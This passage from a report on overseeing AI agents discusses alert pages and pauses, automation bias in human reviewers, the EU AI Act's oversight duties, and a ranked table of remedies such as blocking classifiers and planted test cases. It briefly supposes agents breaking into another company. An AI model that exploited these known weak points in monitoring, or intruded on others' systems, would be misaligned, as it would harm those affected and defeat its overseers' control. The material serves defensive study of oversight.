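If one page in 50 is real, a pause is justified only if the harm it could prevent is more than 49 times the harm done by a needless pause. The potential harm easily exceeds that when agents might break into another company. But staff notice the disruption from each needless pause and seldom see the harm that a justified one prevents. Suppose responders clear 80% of false pages in time to avoid a pause, and each needless pause lasts four hours. Ten false pages a week would stop work for about eight hours. A hundred would stop it for 80 hours, nearly half the week, and managers would be tempted to read "conclusively" as "probably".

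A hospital trial shows both the benefit and the danger of alerts that are hard to override. Strom and colleagues (2010), in *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert*, randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to usual practice or to an alert that almost blocked them from prescribing warfarin with an antibiotic that interacts with it. Clinicians dropped the order after 57% of these alerts, compared with 14% under usual practice. The researchers ended the trial early because the alert had delayed necessary treatment for four patients. Stopping an AI agent halfway through moving a live database could be similarly harmful, though pausing an evaluation rarely is.

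OpenAI's August report doesn't say how many pages the system has sent, how many were false alarms, or how often a team paused in time. Those figures would show whether the rule works.

### The European duty to enable awareness

The European Union's AI Act is unusual among laws in naming automation bias. Article 14(4)(b) covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Providers must design and deliver these systems so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on the systems' output. A coding agent would usually fall outside this category.

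The duty does not yet apply. It was due to take effect for most high-risk systems in August 2026, but amendments that entered into force on 27 July postponed it. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), it will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

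Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, doubt that awareness is enough. A provider could respond to the duty by just adding a warning to the instructions. The Act also places this duty on the provider, who controls the interface, although the customer controls the workload, training and staffing that help cause the bias. Article 26 requires customers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but doesn't mention automation bias.

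Other research supports their doubt. Urging people to be attentive did not reduce the vigilance decrement, and the doctors misled by flawed advice in the trial by Qazi and colleagues had all taken a course on AI. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so the course may have helped somewhat, but it did not fully protect them.

Laux and Ruschemeier argue that Article 14 also requires oversight to be effective, so a warning that changes nothing should not satisfy it. This reading is reasonable but hard to enforce. One wrong approval cannot prove that a reviewer was biased, since a careful person can make the same mistake. An expert would have to examine many decisions, for example to see whether the times between them suggest that nobody was reading. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the technical standards under the Act should refer to the current state of research, and that the "gold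 standard" could be to test each oversight arrangement for automation bias. They expect legislators to find such testing too expensive to require everywhere. Planted cases would make it fairly cheap for an arrangement that handles many similar approvals.

### Ranking the evidence

The order below reflects how well each remedy has been shown to reduce missed problems, with extra weight for tests on agents' actions:

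| Remedy | Best evidence | Tested on agent monitoring? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Classifier that approves or blocks | Large advantage over people on the same commands, measured by the seller | Yes |
| 2. Prompts with the full facts | Unsafe approvals fell from 55% to 33%; the extra benefit of stating the consequence is uncertain | Yes, with volunteers |
| 3. Stopping by default | Randomised hospital trial, ended early because of delayed treatment | Automatic blocking only; no results for the 30-minute rule |
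| 4. Planted cases | Laboratory gains that depend on close resemblance to real targets | Only to measure reviewers |
| 5. Judging before seeing the verdict | Experiments with AI advice, in which some people still deferred later | Never |
| 6. Fewer, better-ranked alerts | Comparison of two hospitals | Only in simulations |
| 7. Awareness of automation bias | Little sign of benefit | Never |

The first two rankings are less certain than they look, because one rests on a company's study of its own product and the other on 20 unpaid volunteers per prompt. In practice, the fourth remedy, planting test cases, might deserve to come first, because a company that does this before changing anything else can check whether its own reviewers miss fewer of them after each change.
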